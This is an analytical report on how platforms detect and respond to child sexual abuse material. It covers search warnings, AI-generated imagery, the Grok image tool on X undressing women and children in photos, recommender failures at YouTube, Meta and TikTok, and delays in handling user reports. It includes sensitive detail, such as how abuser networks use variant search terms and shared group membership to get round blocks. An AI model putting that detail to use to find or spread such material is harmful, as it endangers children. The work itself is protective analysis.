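A search query is an unusually clear signal because the user has typed what they want. The platform can return no results, remove the query from its suggestions, show a warning, or combine these. Blocking also affects some people who mean no harm, including survivors looking for help and parents trying to understand something they saw. A warning that links to support services harms them less, so platforms can show it on weaker evidence.

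In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that Instagram warned users that the results of some searches might include child sexual abuse material (CSAM), then let them choose between finding help and seeing the results anyway. It is hard to see why a company should offer results it has just told the user may be criminal. Instagram removed the option to see them after the Journal asked about it.

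Some evidence suggests that blocking and warnings together reduce searches. Google and Microsoft introduced both in 2013, and Steel (2015, Child Abuse & Neglect) found that web searches for CSAM fell by 67% in the following year. The measures received a lot of publicity, and some people may have moved to services that the study did not cover, so demand for the images probably fell by less than 67%.

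A randomised experiment gives better evidence about warnings alone. Prichard and colleagues (2022), in the journal Sexual Abuse, advertised a fake website that appeared to offer lawful pornography with performers who had just reached adulthood. They randomly assigned 419 men who clicked to go straight to the site or to see one of several warnings first. Nearly three-quarters of those who saw no warning tried to enter. About half of those warned that the police could trace them or that the material might be illegal did so. Warnings about harm had weaker effects.

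Random assignment makes it very likely that the warnings caused the difference. But these men were looking for something legal, and many may have clicked out of curiosity. Someone who has collected CSAM for years already knows it's illegal and may ignore a warning. The experiment also couldn't follow the men who left, so some may have gone to another site.

In a trial in Britain, a large pornography site showed a warning with a chatbot to people who had searched for sexual images of children. The chatbot offered to put them in touch with Stop It Now, a confidential helpline for people worried about their own sexual thoughts or behaviour. Scanlan and colleagues (2024) found in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* that the chatbot appeared 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for more information, 490 visits to the helpline's website and about 68 calls or online chats.

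That is one call or chat for roughly every 41,000 times the message appeared. This rate understates the share of people who responded, because many of those appearances would have been to the same people, and showing the message again costs the site almost nothing. Searches for such images on the site also fell during the trial. The trial had no randomly chosen group that saw no warning, so nobody can say how much of the fall the chatbot caused. A site with that many searches could easily run such a comparison.

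### AI-generated images and the Grok case

A newly generated image isn't on any hash list yet, even if it shows a child whom police identified years ago. Once analysts have graded a realistic AI image as illegal, they can add it to a list like any other image, as the IWF does. Platforms can then use the list to block copies of that image, but a generator can produce thousands of new ones in the time it takes to grade one.

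AI-generated abuse videos have increased fastest, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026). The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that 4,586 of the 449,298 still images the IWF recorded in 2025, about 1%, were AI-generated. Its analysts could once often recognise such images by their glossy look, but many are now grainy and badly lit like ordinary photographs, so some of the other 99% may also be synthetic.

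Companies seem to recognise even fewer. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* says that staff labelled more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while companies had marked just over 11,000. Some companies may have left the form's box for AI-generated content empty, so the gap doesn't prove that their classifiers missed the images. Either way, investigators often receive reports with no warning that the image may be synthetic.

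The total number of AI-related reports is also misleading, because most concerned suspected CSAM in data for training AI models. Of the 1.5 million reports NCMEC received in 2025, 1.1 million were of this kind and came from Amazon's AI services, and they contained nothing that police could act on. About 182,000 involved users who had generated such images, possessed them or tried to make them.

One company ran both Grok, the AI image generator built into X, and X itself, which distributed the images Grok made. In late December 2025, X let users edit any posted picture with Grok in one click, and people quickly used it to undress women and children. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), estimates how often this happened, using a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced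 and posted between 29 December and 8 January.

Of the sampled images, 12,995 (65%) were classed as sexualised, including 101 (0.5%) that showed people who appeared to be children. At the same rates, the full 4.6 million images would include about 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 would show children, or roughly one every 41 seconds. Because the estimate for children is based on only 101 images, chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

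CCDH's definitions affect the estimate more than chance does. It counted realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so many of the 23,000 may not meet the legal definition of CSAM. But reviewers counted only people who were clearly under 18, which leaves out many older teenagers. An AI tool helped select the images they checked, so the total excludes any it missed. The researchers didn't see the prompts or the original pictures, so they couldn't tell how many images showed real children or had been sexualised before Grok edited them.

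Even so, these images made up 0.5% of Grok's output, which made them about 500 times as common as the violating uploads in the earlier example. The same classifier, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, would have caught about 20,700 of the 23,000 images with only 4,600 false alarms, a precision of 82%. Each false alarm would have denied a user one edited picture. X could have checked each image before Grok posted it, or refused all sexualised edits of photographs of people, which would have removed the need to estimate anyone's age.

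X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. CCDH's sample ended on 8 January, so it can't show whether either restriction worked. Biometric Update's *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes* noted that officials in France, Germany and Ireland were among those who criticised the company.

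## What does a company do once a failure is known, and do the fixes last?

A company that learns its recommender has surfaced sexualised images of minors can remove those images in minutes, but repairing the recommender takes much longer. YouTube in 2019, Meta in 2023 and TikTok in 2025 all announced changes after this or a similar warning. In each case, outsiders found much the same failure three to six months later.

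### From alarm to repair

Security engineers already have a standard order for handling an incident. The 2012 guide from NIST, the US standards agency, runs from detection and analysis through containment, removal of the cause and recovery to a review afterwards. A recommender failure needs roughly the same steps, spread over more departments. Job titles differ between companies, but a typical division of the work looks like this:

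| Step | Usual owner | How the work gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the failure and preserve evidence | Specialist reviewers, lawyers | Someone deletes the post before anyone records why the system recommended it |
| Grade its severity | Policy staff | They grade the single post, which may be lawful |
| Contain it | Reviewers, engineers on call | The block covers only one phrase or one part of the app |
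| Find the cause | Ranking engineers | Nobody tells them, because the post has already gone |
| Change the model or filter | Ranking engineers, product managers | The change would cost views, so it waits |
| Add a test for recurrence | Engineers who maintain the safeguard | Nothing visibly breaks if they skip it |
| Measure the result | Data analysts | The company counts removals instead |

Suppose a viewer reports that after a video of a school swimming gala, autoplay played a series of strangers' home videos with sexual comments underneath. The reviewer who confirms this has to save the videos and the details engineers will need: what the viewer had watched before, the order of the videos, which version of the ranking model was running and which source of candidates supplied each video. Platforms usually keep such logs for a limited time, so if the report waits two months, the logs may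 be deleted before engineers see it. Lawyers need to be involved because storing or copying CSAM can be a crime even when done to preserve evidence.

Severity depends on whether a child is in danger now, whether the images are illegal, how many people saw them and whether the platform recommended them. A reviewer who grades the home videos one by one will find that each is lawful and close the report. To escalate it (pass it to people with the power to do more), the reviewer needs a place on the reporting form to record that the recommendations are unacceptable even though the posts are acceptable. Otherwise, the ranking engineers may never hear about the problem.

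Containment can be narrow or broad. Staff can remove the comments, block a search phrase, stop autoplay from leading to strangers' children, or switch off a suggestion feature completely. The broad options work quickly only if engineers have built the switch in advance and someone senior is willing to use it. Before deleting anything, staff should also copy the list of other videos that the recommender places closest to the reported ones, which will include many that the viewer never reached.

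Once engineers have changed the model or filter, they need a test that would catch a regression, where a later change to the system breaks a safeguard that used to work. In this example, they could keep the viewing history that led to the failure, without the images, and run each new version of the recommender on it. If a version recommended too many videos of strangers' children, they would not release it. A single check after the repair is not enough, because YouTube says it updates its recommendation system "all the time".

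### Why removal leaves the association in place

Suppose the 60 accounts that linked the two home videos earlier have all watched the same 500 videos of this kind, which gives 124,750 linked pairs. Users report 25 of the videos and the platform removes them. The remaining 475 still form 112,575 pairs, or 90% of the original number. The 60 accounts keep nearly all of their viewing history, so their vectors hardly change. If a feed has room for 20 of the videos, it fills up with the next 20.

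Banning the 60 accounts helps, but some of the links would survive that too, because other people have since clicked on the recommended videos.

Engineers can remove the association by deleting the 60 accounts' activity from the training data and retraining the model. The safety team needs its own copy of those records first, because they are the best evidence of which accounts behave suspiciously. Alternatively, engineers can leave the association in place and stop the system from acting on it, for example by never recommending content showing strangers' children to accounts with this viewing pattern. This is faster and also covers new uploads, which a content-based system would place near the old ones.

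Facebook's group recommendations in 2023 look like an example of this. *Meta Is Struggling to Boot Pedophiles Off Facebook and Instagram*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, says the newspaper reported several groups with a violent sexual theme, which Meta then removed. Within two weeks, Facebook was recommending a group of 1,800 members with the same theme, this time about children. The Journal could not see inside the recommender, so it could not tell whether an old association had survived or a new group had grown quickly. In either case, removing the groups had not stopped Facebook from recommending others like them.

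The same thing happened with search suggestions. When the Journal asked about a phrase that Instagram's search box had suggested, Meta blocked the phrase, but the search box then suggested others on the same theme. Blocking one phrase doesn't change the record of what else people with that interest search for.

The overlap in membership that a recommender uses to suggest groups to users can also help reviewers find harmful groups. Thiel's team at Stanford gave Meta an analysis of groups popular with this community. Thiel told the Journal that the groups were easy to rank by how many members they shared, and that those at the top were "overwhelmingly problematic". Some were still running five months later.

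### YouTube, 2019

YouTube first dealt with comments. At the end of February 2019 it promised to turn them off on nearly all videos featuring children. Associated Press' *YouTube Suspends Comments On Videos Of Kids* (2019) reported that this would take several months. Turning off comments made it harder for adults to sexualise the children publicly or point each other to more videos, but it did not change which videos YouTube recommended together. The Brazilian girl's video that reached 400,000 views spread months after YouTube knew adults were seeking out such videos.

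On 3 June Tubefilter's *YouTube's "Wormhole" Of Videos And Comments Fetishizing Young Children Is Still Thriving* (2019) reported that the videos and comments were still there. Many of the videos exposed in February seemed to be copies that strangers had taken from families' accounts and uploaded again, so parents would not remove them by deleting the originals.

YouTube's reply to the Berkman Klein findings came the same month. In YouTube's *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families* (2019), the company listed several changes:

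- It barred younger children from live streaming unless an adult was clearly with them.
- It had begun using a classifier that helped it remove twice as many abusive comments.
- It had limited recommendations of tens of millions of videos that showed minors in risky situations.
- It had updated the classifier that finds videos which may put minors at risk, so that these protections would cover more of them.

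Only the third change addressed the recommender. YouTube reported how many videos it had applied this change to, but not how often people who watched one child's video were still recommended a video of another stranger's child next.

Business Standard's *YouTube not to shut 'guidance' despite abuse issues* reported that YouTube still would not stop recommending videos of children altogether, because recommendations were its biggest source of traffic and creators depended on them. YouTube may have considered stopping them. Lifehacker Australia quoted Fisher, one of the New York Times reporters, as saying that YouTube first told him it was "trending in that direction" and then "clarified" that the recommendations would stay.

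YouTube could already recognise videos of children well enough to turn off comments on tens of millions of them, so detection was not the main obstacle. Its argument about creators has some force for families who earn a living from their channels, but much less for a parent who uploads a home video for the grandparents and gains nothing when strangers watch it. For videos of children, YouTube could have turned off recommendations by default and let channels ask to have them restored. Children on professional family channels would still have been exposed, but the families at the centre of the Berkman Klein findings would mostly have been protected without having to know about the problem.

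Even the repair to comments was incomplete. In September, six months after the promise, the technology site CNET found videos of children with comments still open and sent YouTube a list. YouTube soon closed the comments on at least half of them, Firstpost (2019) reported, and said it had suspended comments on hundreds of millions of videos. A total that large could still leave many videos open to comments. If YouTube had treated 300 million videos and those were 99% of the ones that qualified, about 3 million would have remained open. Also in September, after a $170 million penalty over children's data, the company pledged to disable comments on all videos directed at children, according to VideoNuze's *YouTube pledged to disable comments on videos with young kids. It hasn't*.

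### Meta's task force, 2023

Meta set up its child-safety task force in June 2023, after the findings by Stanford and the Journal, and at times more than 100 employees worked on it. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office called this an "anemic response". In the letter, senators said they had already shown Meta's executives a similar failure, in which Instagram recommended eating-disorder content to children. If the two failures were alike, both came partly from the same fault in how Instagram picks recommendations, and Meta had treated them as separate problems.

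Meta's *Our Work To Fight Online Predators* (December 2023) describes several changes that went beyond removing posts. Meta put its blocked terms into one central list, so that a new entry took effect on Facebook and Instagram at the same time. It looked for more terms by checking what people typed in the same session as a known one. It used more than 60 signals to flag adults as suspicious, then stopped those adults from following one another on Instagram and stopped recommending them to each other there. On Facebook, Meta stopped suggesting groups in which too many members looked suspicious and hid groups from search if their membership overlapped with groups it had removed. These last measures use the same overlap in behaviour that had connected the network.

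The figures are much less informative than the list of changes. Meta published two sets, the second in January 2024:

| Action | August 2023 | August to December 2023 | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts disabled for breaking rules on child sexual exploitation | Over 500,000 | Over 2.6 million | About 520,000 |
| Accounts disabled automatically for suspicious signals | Over 20,000 | Over 90,000 | About 18,000 |

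Meta was disabling accounts at about the same rate in the autumn as in August. The problem may have stayed the same size while Meta caught a steady share of it, or it may have grown while Meta caught a smaller share. The same people may also have kept opening new accounts, although Meta said it had blocked more than 250,000 devices on Instagram to prevent this. Meta also removed more than 190,000 groups from Facebook's search results, but it did not say how many similar groups remained or how often Facebook still recommended one.

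Five months after the task force began, the Journal and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection ran tests and found that Meta's systems were still promoting such groups and accounts. In May, an outside researcher had reported a network of Instagram accounts that live-streamed child sexual abuse. Meta said in October that it had taken down hundreds of the accounts, but the Canadian centre found that related accounts were still broadcasting more than five months after the report. A Meta spokesman conceded that the work had gone more slowly than the company would have liked.

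Meta gave much the same reason as YouTube for not going further. Its spokesman said bluntly restricting features would be unreasonable because they also connect people with acceptable content, such as cancer support groups and job listings. That is a good argument against switching off all group recommendations, but it does not explain why Facebook kept recommending the kinds of groups that Stanford had already listed for Meta.

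Another reason may be that senior executives had told safety engineers earlier in 2023 to give priority to reducing "advertiser friction" and avoiding mistakes that limited well-meant use, according to planning documents the Journal saw. The documents ranked both above traditional work on harmful content such as child exploitation. An engineer who follows that ranking will hold back any fix that might wrongly hide innocent groups. Meta replied that keeping people safe was the team's top priority as a matter of course, but it laid off some child-safety specialists that year.

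Meta also handled reports differently depending on how they reached the company. When a Journal test account reported groups through the app, Meta often replied that they broke no rule, and it removed them only after the reporters contacted its communications staff. Blunt, one of the reporters, told Marketplace that Meta could take offensive accounts down once a human became involved or someone escalated the case far enough. So Meta was able to act, but many ordinary reports did not reach the people who could do so. The task force found one technical cause, a fault that had been closing user reports unexpectedly, which Meta said it had fixed.

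### Twitter's hash check and Stanford's follow-up

Twitter's hash-matching failure in 2023 was easier to repair, because the check should already have been working. Worryingly, the Stanford Internet Observatory noticed the failure before Twitter did. Twitter fixed it after the Observatory told the company's safety team.

Two simple tests would probably have caught it. In one, engineers add the fingerprint of a harmless picture to the block list, try to upload that picture every few minutes, and raise an alarm if it ever appears. In the other, they monitor the number of matches. If a platform normally finds 10 matches an hour, an hour with none will occur by chance about once in 22,000 hours, or every two and a half years, so engineers can treat an empty hour as a fault.

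Counting matches works less well when only part of the check fails. If the check stops on a route that carries a tenth of the matches, the average falls from 10 an hour to 9, and engineers would need almost four days of data to tell that drop from chance. If they were also uploading the harmless picture by that route, they would find the fault within minutes.

Stanford went back to both platforms in September 2023. Because Twitter had withdrawn the researchers' data access, they could not repeat the hash test. They could still count accounts that advertised self-generated sexual images of minors, and they published the results in Stanford Internet Observatory's *An update on the SG-CSAM ecosystem*:

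| Platform | Likely sellers, original study | Likely sellers, September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 405 | 162 | −60% |
| Twitter | 128 | 81 | −37% |

These falls do not show that the networks shrank, because the team gathered most of the new data in a week, whereas the original study took months. On Twitter it also had to use a slower and less complete method. Finding 162 sellers in about a week is consistent with a network as large as before. The researchers also could not say how many of the accounts belonged to the original network. The counts in both rounds probably include some adults posing as minors, since one person who claimed to be 14 turned out to be an adult whose age another website had already verified.

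The follow-up is more useful on specific safeguards. Instagram had replaced its search warning with a complete block, and both platforms had restricted many of the terms the network used. But close variants of blocked terms still worked on Instagram, and neither company seemed to have a way to track changes in the network's language. The researchers concluded that both companies needed human investigators to keep looking, because a list of blocked terms starts to go out of date as soon as the network's users notice it.

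They also noticed that sellers of lawful adult content on Twitter were urging others to report accounts that claimed to sell images of minors. This might help explain why Twitter seemed to remove such accounts faster than Instagram did. If so, Twitter's faster removals depended partly on volunteers, and could slow down if those people stopped reporting, even if Twitter's own systems stayed the same.

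### TikTok's search suggestions, 2025

The campaign group Global Witness came closer to a proper retest by testing one feature before and after a company said it had acted. The test concerned pornography shown to accounts registered as belonging to 13-year-olds, not sexualised images of minors.

In April 2025, Global Witness researchers doing other work noticed that TikTok was suggesting sexual searches to child accounts. They told TikTok, which said it had taken immediate action. In late July and early August, they set up four new accounts with a stated age of 13 and switched on the mode that should hide sexually suggestive content. BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report* says the app still suggested sexual searches before the researchers had typed anything, and some of those searches led to explicit pornography. Nicolaci da Costa reports in *TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds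 toward pornographic content, report says* that the researchers used factory-reset phones with no search history, so earlier activity on the phones could not explain the suggestions.

When TikTok's fix was retested, all four child accounts again received sexualised suggestions, the radio station WJBC reported. Four accounts are too few to estimate how many children were affected, but enough to cast serious doubt on the fix. If TikTok had reduced the problem to one new child account in ten, the chance of all four encountering it would be 1 in 10,000. Four clean accounts would have been much weaker evidence that the fix worked, because there is about a one in five chance of that result even if a third of accounts are affected.

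TikTok said it had removed videos that broke its rules and launched improvements to its search suggestions. Removing the videos would not by itself stop the app from suggesting sexual searches. Outsiders would need TikTok's count of sexual suggestions to child accounts, before and after the improvements, to know whether they worked.

### What a credible repair would report

A company that wants others to believe in a repair has to measure what the affected feature shows people, before the change and after it, and then measure again some months later. It also has to separate accounts that have already shown an interest in sexualised images of minors from everyone else. With invented figures, the report might look like this:

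| Time of measurement | Violating items per 10,000 recommendations, accounts with the interest | Violating items per 10,000 recommendations, all other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 400 | 0.5 |
| One week after | 20 | 0.4 |
| Three months after | 180 | 0.4 |

After a week the repair seems to have removed 95% of the problem for the first group, but after three months the reduction is only 55%. Neither the second column nor a count of deleted posts would have shown this decline, and the count might well have gone up as the failure returned. The company should also measure neighbouring features, since people who no longer find the images in the feed may find them through search.

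Engineers can test a fix by replaying the same recorded requests through the old and new versions without showing anyone the results. The usual method of leaving some users on the old version would be indefensible here, because it would mean knowingly continuing to supply the images. A replay cannot show how people will adapt to the fix, which is one reason to repeat it later with newer requests.

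Companies can produce figures of this kind when they choose to. In December 2019 YouTube announced that Americans' watch time of borderline content from channels they did not subscribe to had fallen by 70%, according to Firstpost's *YouTube announces 70 percent decline in watch time of 'borderline content'* (2019). YouTube used "borderline" for many kinds of content that come close to breaking its rules, so the figure isn't specific to videos of children. Unlike the totals in YouTube's June statement, though, it measures what people watched.

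The New Mexico First Judicial District Court has ordered Meta to give the state and NCMEC its current rate of detecting new CSAM, report the rate again at least once a year, and improve it by at least 5% over five years. The order does not specify whether that means 5% of the starting rate or five percentage points. If the starting rate were 60%, Meta would have to reach 63% under the first reading and 65% under the second. Meta must also file progress reports every six months, and it may not weaken the required protections during that time unless the state or the court agrees.

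The judge refused to order changes to the recommender's design. He thought such an order would probably conflict with free-speech law and with Section 230, the American statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post. He also found the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". A before-and-after measure would address the objection about vagueness, but not the legal one.

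He did forbid Meta to recommend minors' accounts to adults who have no connection to them. Meta could test its compliance by repeating its June 2019 analysis, in which 26% of the people Instagram recommended to suspected groomers were teenagers. If Meta is following the rule, a repeat in New Mexico that leaves out existing connections should find no minors among the recommended accounts.

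## Why are complaints handled slowly?

Between June and December 2024, Facebook's moderators took a median of nearly 12 hours to decide a user's report of child sexual exploitation. On Threads, which has the same owner, the median was 33 minutes. These figures come from eSafety's *The first regular report on child sexual exploitation and abuse* (2025), for which the Australian regulator used its legal power to question eight companies. The number of reports, staffing and the order in which moderators take reports all affect the wait. Complaints about what a recommender keeps showing people are also harder to file, because the usual forms cover only a single post or account.

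### From the report button to the appeal

In the earlier example, a viewer's app followed a swimming gala video with strangers' home videos that had sexual comments underneath. Finding the reporting form is her first delay. For *Reviewing Child Sexual Abuse Material Reporting Functions on Popular Platforms* (2020), the Canadian Centre for Child Protection tested the reporting tools of 15 services on computers and phones and found Twitter's form hard to locate. Twitter and the desktop version of Discord also required personal details, which can deter people who don't want their names connected with such material. One pornography site required a home address and a declaration under penalty of perjury. On WhatsApp and Skype, reporting a user deleted the chat with them, so the person who complained could no longer forward it to the police.

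She then has to pick a category. Nearly every service in the review lacked an option to report an image explicitly as CSAM, although almost all had a formal tool for copyright complaints. If the closest option is "nudity", her report may join thousands about adults, and the platform won't see that it concerns a minor, which would have moved the report up the queue.

The review is six years old and comes from a charity that campaigns for victims, but later evidence is consistent with it. eSafety's *Snapshot of the first regular report on child sexual exploitation and abuse* (2025) found that WhatsApp still had no category for reporting child sexual exploitation and that people had to log in to report a YouTube video. eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 3*, which covers the second half of 2025, called the new reporting form for Google Messages lengthy and complicated. In those six months, Google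 received no reports of child sexual exploitation from Google Messages users anywhere in the world.

Software usually scores a report before a person reads it. Meta and WhatsApp told eSafety that they combine many signals into a priority score, and that the order of the queue changes as new reports arrive. Neither guarantees human review at any score. A report about a lawful home video will probably score low, so more serious reports that arrive later can go ahead of it.

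When the viewer's report finally reaches a reviewer, the review may take less than a minute. The reviewer opens the one video attached to the report and closes the case if he finds nothing against the rules. If he suspects a crime, he may have to pass the case to a specialist, who has her own queue.

The viewer can usually appeal, which sends the same video back for another review. In 2022 Microsoft told eSafety that it took two days on average to respond to such reports, and 19 days if a report needed a second review.

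In October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, criticised how Facebook and Instagram handle reports and appeals. Its preliminary view was that people who tried to flag illegal content, including CSAM, met unnecessary steps and deceptive design, and that people who appealed could not add an explanation or evidence. Without an explanation, the second reviewer sees only what the first one saw. Meta denied breaking the law and said it had already changed its reporting options and appeals. The findings were not a ruling, and Meta had the right to respond before the Commission reached a decision.

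### The arithmetic of a queue

Suppose a team of reviewers can clear 100 reports an hour. The simplest model of a queue gives the average time from a report's arrival to a decision, in hours:

average time = 1 ÷ (reports the team can clear per hour − reports arriving per hour)

If 90 reports arrive each hour, the average wait is 6 minutes. If 99 arrive, the wait is an hour, so 10% more reports make it ten times as long. If 120 arrive, the formula no longer applies, and the backlog grows by 20 reports an hour, or 480 a day, for as long as the surge lasts.

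The model treats the team as one very fast reviewer who takes reports in order of arrival. It assumes that reports arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 36 seconds, and that nobody withdraws a report. Real reports come in bursts, such as when a video spreads or a newspaper publishes an investigation, so real waits are usually longer than the model predicts.

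Platforms don't take reports in order of arrival, and they shouldn't. A child in danger today can't wait behind a dispute about a beach photograph. But priority for some reports means delay for others. Suppose the 99 reports an hour consist of 50 urgent ones, 40 that are clear but less urgent, and 9 about borderline images, and that reviewers always take the most serious report waiting:

| Type of report | Arrivals per hour | Average time, in order of arrival | Average time, most serious first |
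|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 50 | 1 hour | 1.8 minutes |
| Clear but less urgent | 40 | 1 hour | 12.5 minutes |
| Borderline | 9 | 1 hour | 9.9 hours |

The average wait across all 99 reports is still an hour, because changing the review order adds no capacity. Borderline reports are 9% of the total but now account for 90% of the waiting time.

Delays get much worse when the team is overloaded. Suppose 120 reports arrive an hour, of which 50 are urgent, 45 are less urgent and 25 are borderline. The team can review 100 an hour, so it still keeps up with the first two groups, but it has time for only 5 of the 25 borderline reports. The backlog therefore grows by 480 borderline reports a day. After a week it contains 3,360, and the next person to send a borderline report will wait 28 days.

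The company's median response time would still be under ten minutes, because reviewers handle four out of five reports quickly. The median also excludes reports that are still undecided. A company could therefore publish an accurate and excellent figure while people who complain about borderline images hear nothing for a month.

### One post at a time

Even a quick answer may not help the viewer, because she is complaining about the sequence of videos, and each one may be lawful.

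She could report all 20 videos, but each report may go to a different reviewer, who could correctly find that the video breaks no rule. She could press "not interested", if the app has such a button. This may clear the videos from her own feed, but the platform would still link them for everyone else, and she would no longer see the pattern and be able to report it. She could also write to the help centre, where staff can usually answer questions about accounts but can't change a ranking model.

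Her complaint has no obvious team to go to inside the company, because reviewers handle single posts and ranking engineers mostly find problems to work on through measurements and experiments. Google, Meta and Snap told eSafety that they test their recommenders to ensure they don't amplify unlawful or harmful material. If somebody passed them on, complaints like hers would be ideal cases for those tests.

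When platforms handle reports one post at a time, they also miss patterns across reports. Suppose 300 people each report one video from a cluster of 500 that the recommender treats as closely related. Most of the videos get one report or none, which is too few to stand out. If the platform grouped reports using the similarity measurements it already calculates for recommendations, it would see 300 complaints about one cluster.

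Reporting forms that focus on a single piece of content cause problems elsewhere too. According to eSafety, people could report nude images they received in Apple's iMessage, but they could not report a threat to publish an image that had never appeared there. A victim of sexual extortion might therefore only be able to report a picture of himself.

Knowing the children involved doesn't necessarily help either. Cheryl Coyle, a former elementary school principal, told the New Mexico First Judicial District Court that she spent a disproportionate part of the school day reporting problems to Instagram on her pupils' behalf, when she should have been in the classroom or supervising lunch "instead of fighting with Instagram". Her testimony covers harm to pupils in general, so it doesn't show how Instagram handles sexualised images in particular. But a principal can often identify a child, an account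 holder and a pattern of behaviour in minutes, and ordinary reporting forms make almost no use of that knowledge.

### Who reads the reports

Most of the people who read user reports are contractors. Meta told eSafety that in September 2024 it employed no content moderators directly and contracted 31,443, not counting WhatsApp's. About 1,935 Meta employees, roughly one for every 16 moderators, worked on related tasks such as quality checks, escalations and managing the contractors. Snap had 89 moderators on its own staff and 1,803 on contract.

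Outsourcing lets a company add people quickly, and contractors may be just as careful as employees. But it makes reports that don't fit the rulebook harder to resolve. Contractors who think the recommender is at fault have to convince a supervisor, then somebody at the platform, then an engineer. They have little reason to try if their employer measures them by how many reports they close.

Language matters especially for borderline images, because a reviewer who can't read the comments sees only a family video. At the end of 2024, Meta's contracted moderators worked in 85 languages, Google's moderators in 79, WhatsApp's in 10 and Apple's in six. WhatsApp's 10 did not include Vietnamese, Cantonese or Punjabi, which are among the five languages other than English that Australians speak most at home. Twitter's moderators covered 12 languages in 2023, according to eSafety's *Basic Online Safety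 Expectations* (2023). Automated translation helps with plain text, but eSafety does not accept it as a substitute for moderators who know the language, because it can lose context and cultural nuance, and coded sexual remarks depend on both.

Covering more languages also slows decisions. If the team that clears 100 reports an hour splits into ten language teams that clear 10 each, and each receives 9 an hour, everyone is as busy as before. But the average time to a decision rises from 6 minutes to an hour, because a Vietnamese speaker with nothing to do can't take a report in Punjabi.

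Limits on who may see CSAM can delay complaints in the same way. Companies restrict access to suspected material for good reasons, including the criminal law, the privacy of victims and the strain on reviewers who look at it every day. But each restriction moves reports from a large shared queue to a small one, where a burst of reports or one absent specialist causes a much longer delay.

Companies also have a financial reason to keep queues long. In the model, a team that is busy 90% of the time answers in 6 minutes, while a team that is busy 99% of the time takes an hour but costs about 9% less per report. A manager responsible for the budget will notice that saving, but the people who wait longer are outside the company.

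Legal risk may be part of why copyright owners got proper complaint forms much earlier than victims of abuse. An American platform that ignores valid copyright notices risks losing its protection against claims for damages. Platforms have usually faced no comparable risk if they took a month to handle a complaint about a borderline image of a child, although some newer laws set deadlines for certain reports.

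### Response times from 2022 to 2025

The table gives median times, supplied to eSafety by the companies, for reports of child sexual exploitation that human moderators reviewed in the second half of 2024. The last column covers cases that the platform's own software flagged first.

| Service | User reports worldwide | Median time, user reports | Median time, automated flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 6,700,000 | 11 h 46 min | 11 h 21 min |
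| Instagram | 2,100,000 | 8 h 58 min | 1 h 8 min |
| Snapchat | 1,361,148 | 1 h 30 min | 3 min |
| WhatsApp messages | 811,208 | 27 h 1 min | 3 h 1 min |
| Discord | 86,990 | 58 min | 21 min |
| Threads | 46,900 | 33 min | 41 min |
| Microsoft Teams | 778 | 1 h 41 min | 12 h 53 min |
| Google Drive | 207 | 7 h 12 min | 18 min |

On Snapchat, user reports took 30 times as long to handle as automated flags, and on Instagram about eight times as long. Part of the difference is reasonable, since an automated flag may come with a match to a known image, while a user's report may come with only a category. But Teams handled user reports much faster than automated flags, so user reports don't have to be slower.

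Facebook's 12-hour average is too long for a simple shortage of moderators to explain. Facebook received about 1,525 of these reports an hour, and the simple model would give a 12-hour average only if the moderators' capacity exceeded that rate by just one report every 12 hours. No company could match capacity to demand that closely for six months. More probably, reports were waiting behind higher-scoring ones, for a specialist, or for moderators to clear an earlier surge. If so, changing the order of review or the handovers would help more than hiring more general moderators.

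WhatsApp's median of 27 hours is partly an assumption. The company did not log which enforcement action followed from which report, so it assumed that its software took the maximum of 24 hours to put a report in the queue, and added the 3 hours that followed. The true median could be much shorter. WhatsApp also counted only accounts that it went on to ban, so the figure leaves out valid reports that it wrongly rejected. Discord and Google also said their figures measured the time until they took action, so the services in the table did not all measure the same thing.

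Subject to that caution, several services have become faster. Between 2022 and 2024, Microsoft cut its median response time from three days to 1 hour 41 minutes on Teams and from 24 hours to 1 hour 8 minutes on Xbox. Discord reported 6 to 13 hours in eSafety's 2023 round, depending on the part of the service, and 58 minutes in 2024. Snap reported four minutes in 2022 and an hour and a half in 2024, but eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 2* found that it had cut this to 11 minutes in the first half of 2025. Snap's figures show that a service with more than a million such reports can become slower, but can also cut the wait by almost nine-tenths within months.

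A fast answer may still be wrong. In the 2023 round, TikTok reported a median response time of 5.2 minutes for public photos and videos and 7.4 hours for direct messages. In the Maldita.es test of November 2026, TikTok took no action on most of the abuse videos reported to it. None of these figures measures how long the platform takes to reach the right decision, which is what a complainant needs to know.

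Google and Twitter did not supply median times in 2023. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* records that Google received a formal warning for failing to answer several of the regulator's questions. X Corp., Twitter's owner, left some boxes blank and received a penalty notice for 610,500 Australian dollars. It went to court instead of paying, and the regulator then sued. Two years later, Apple said it had not been tracking the time it took, and Google said it had no "readily available data" for YouTube.

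### What the companies say

Google said that the company itself detects 99% of the child sexual exploitation material on YouTube and removes most of that within minutes of its software flagging it. The 99% figure excludes material that nobody found, and it doesn't measure how long people who report the remaining 1% will wait. Apple said that a person reviews every report of suspected material and that it was setting up a way to measure how long this takes. Google reasonably explained that its worst figure, a median of 99 hours on its Meet video service, came from one complicated report.

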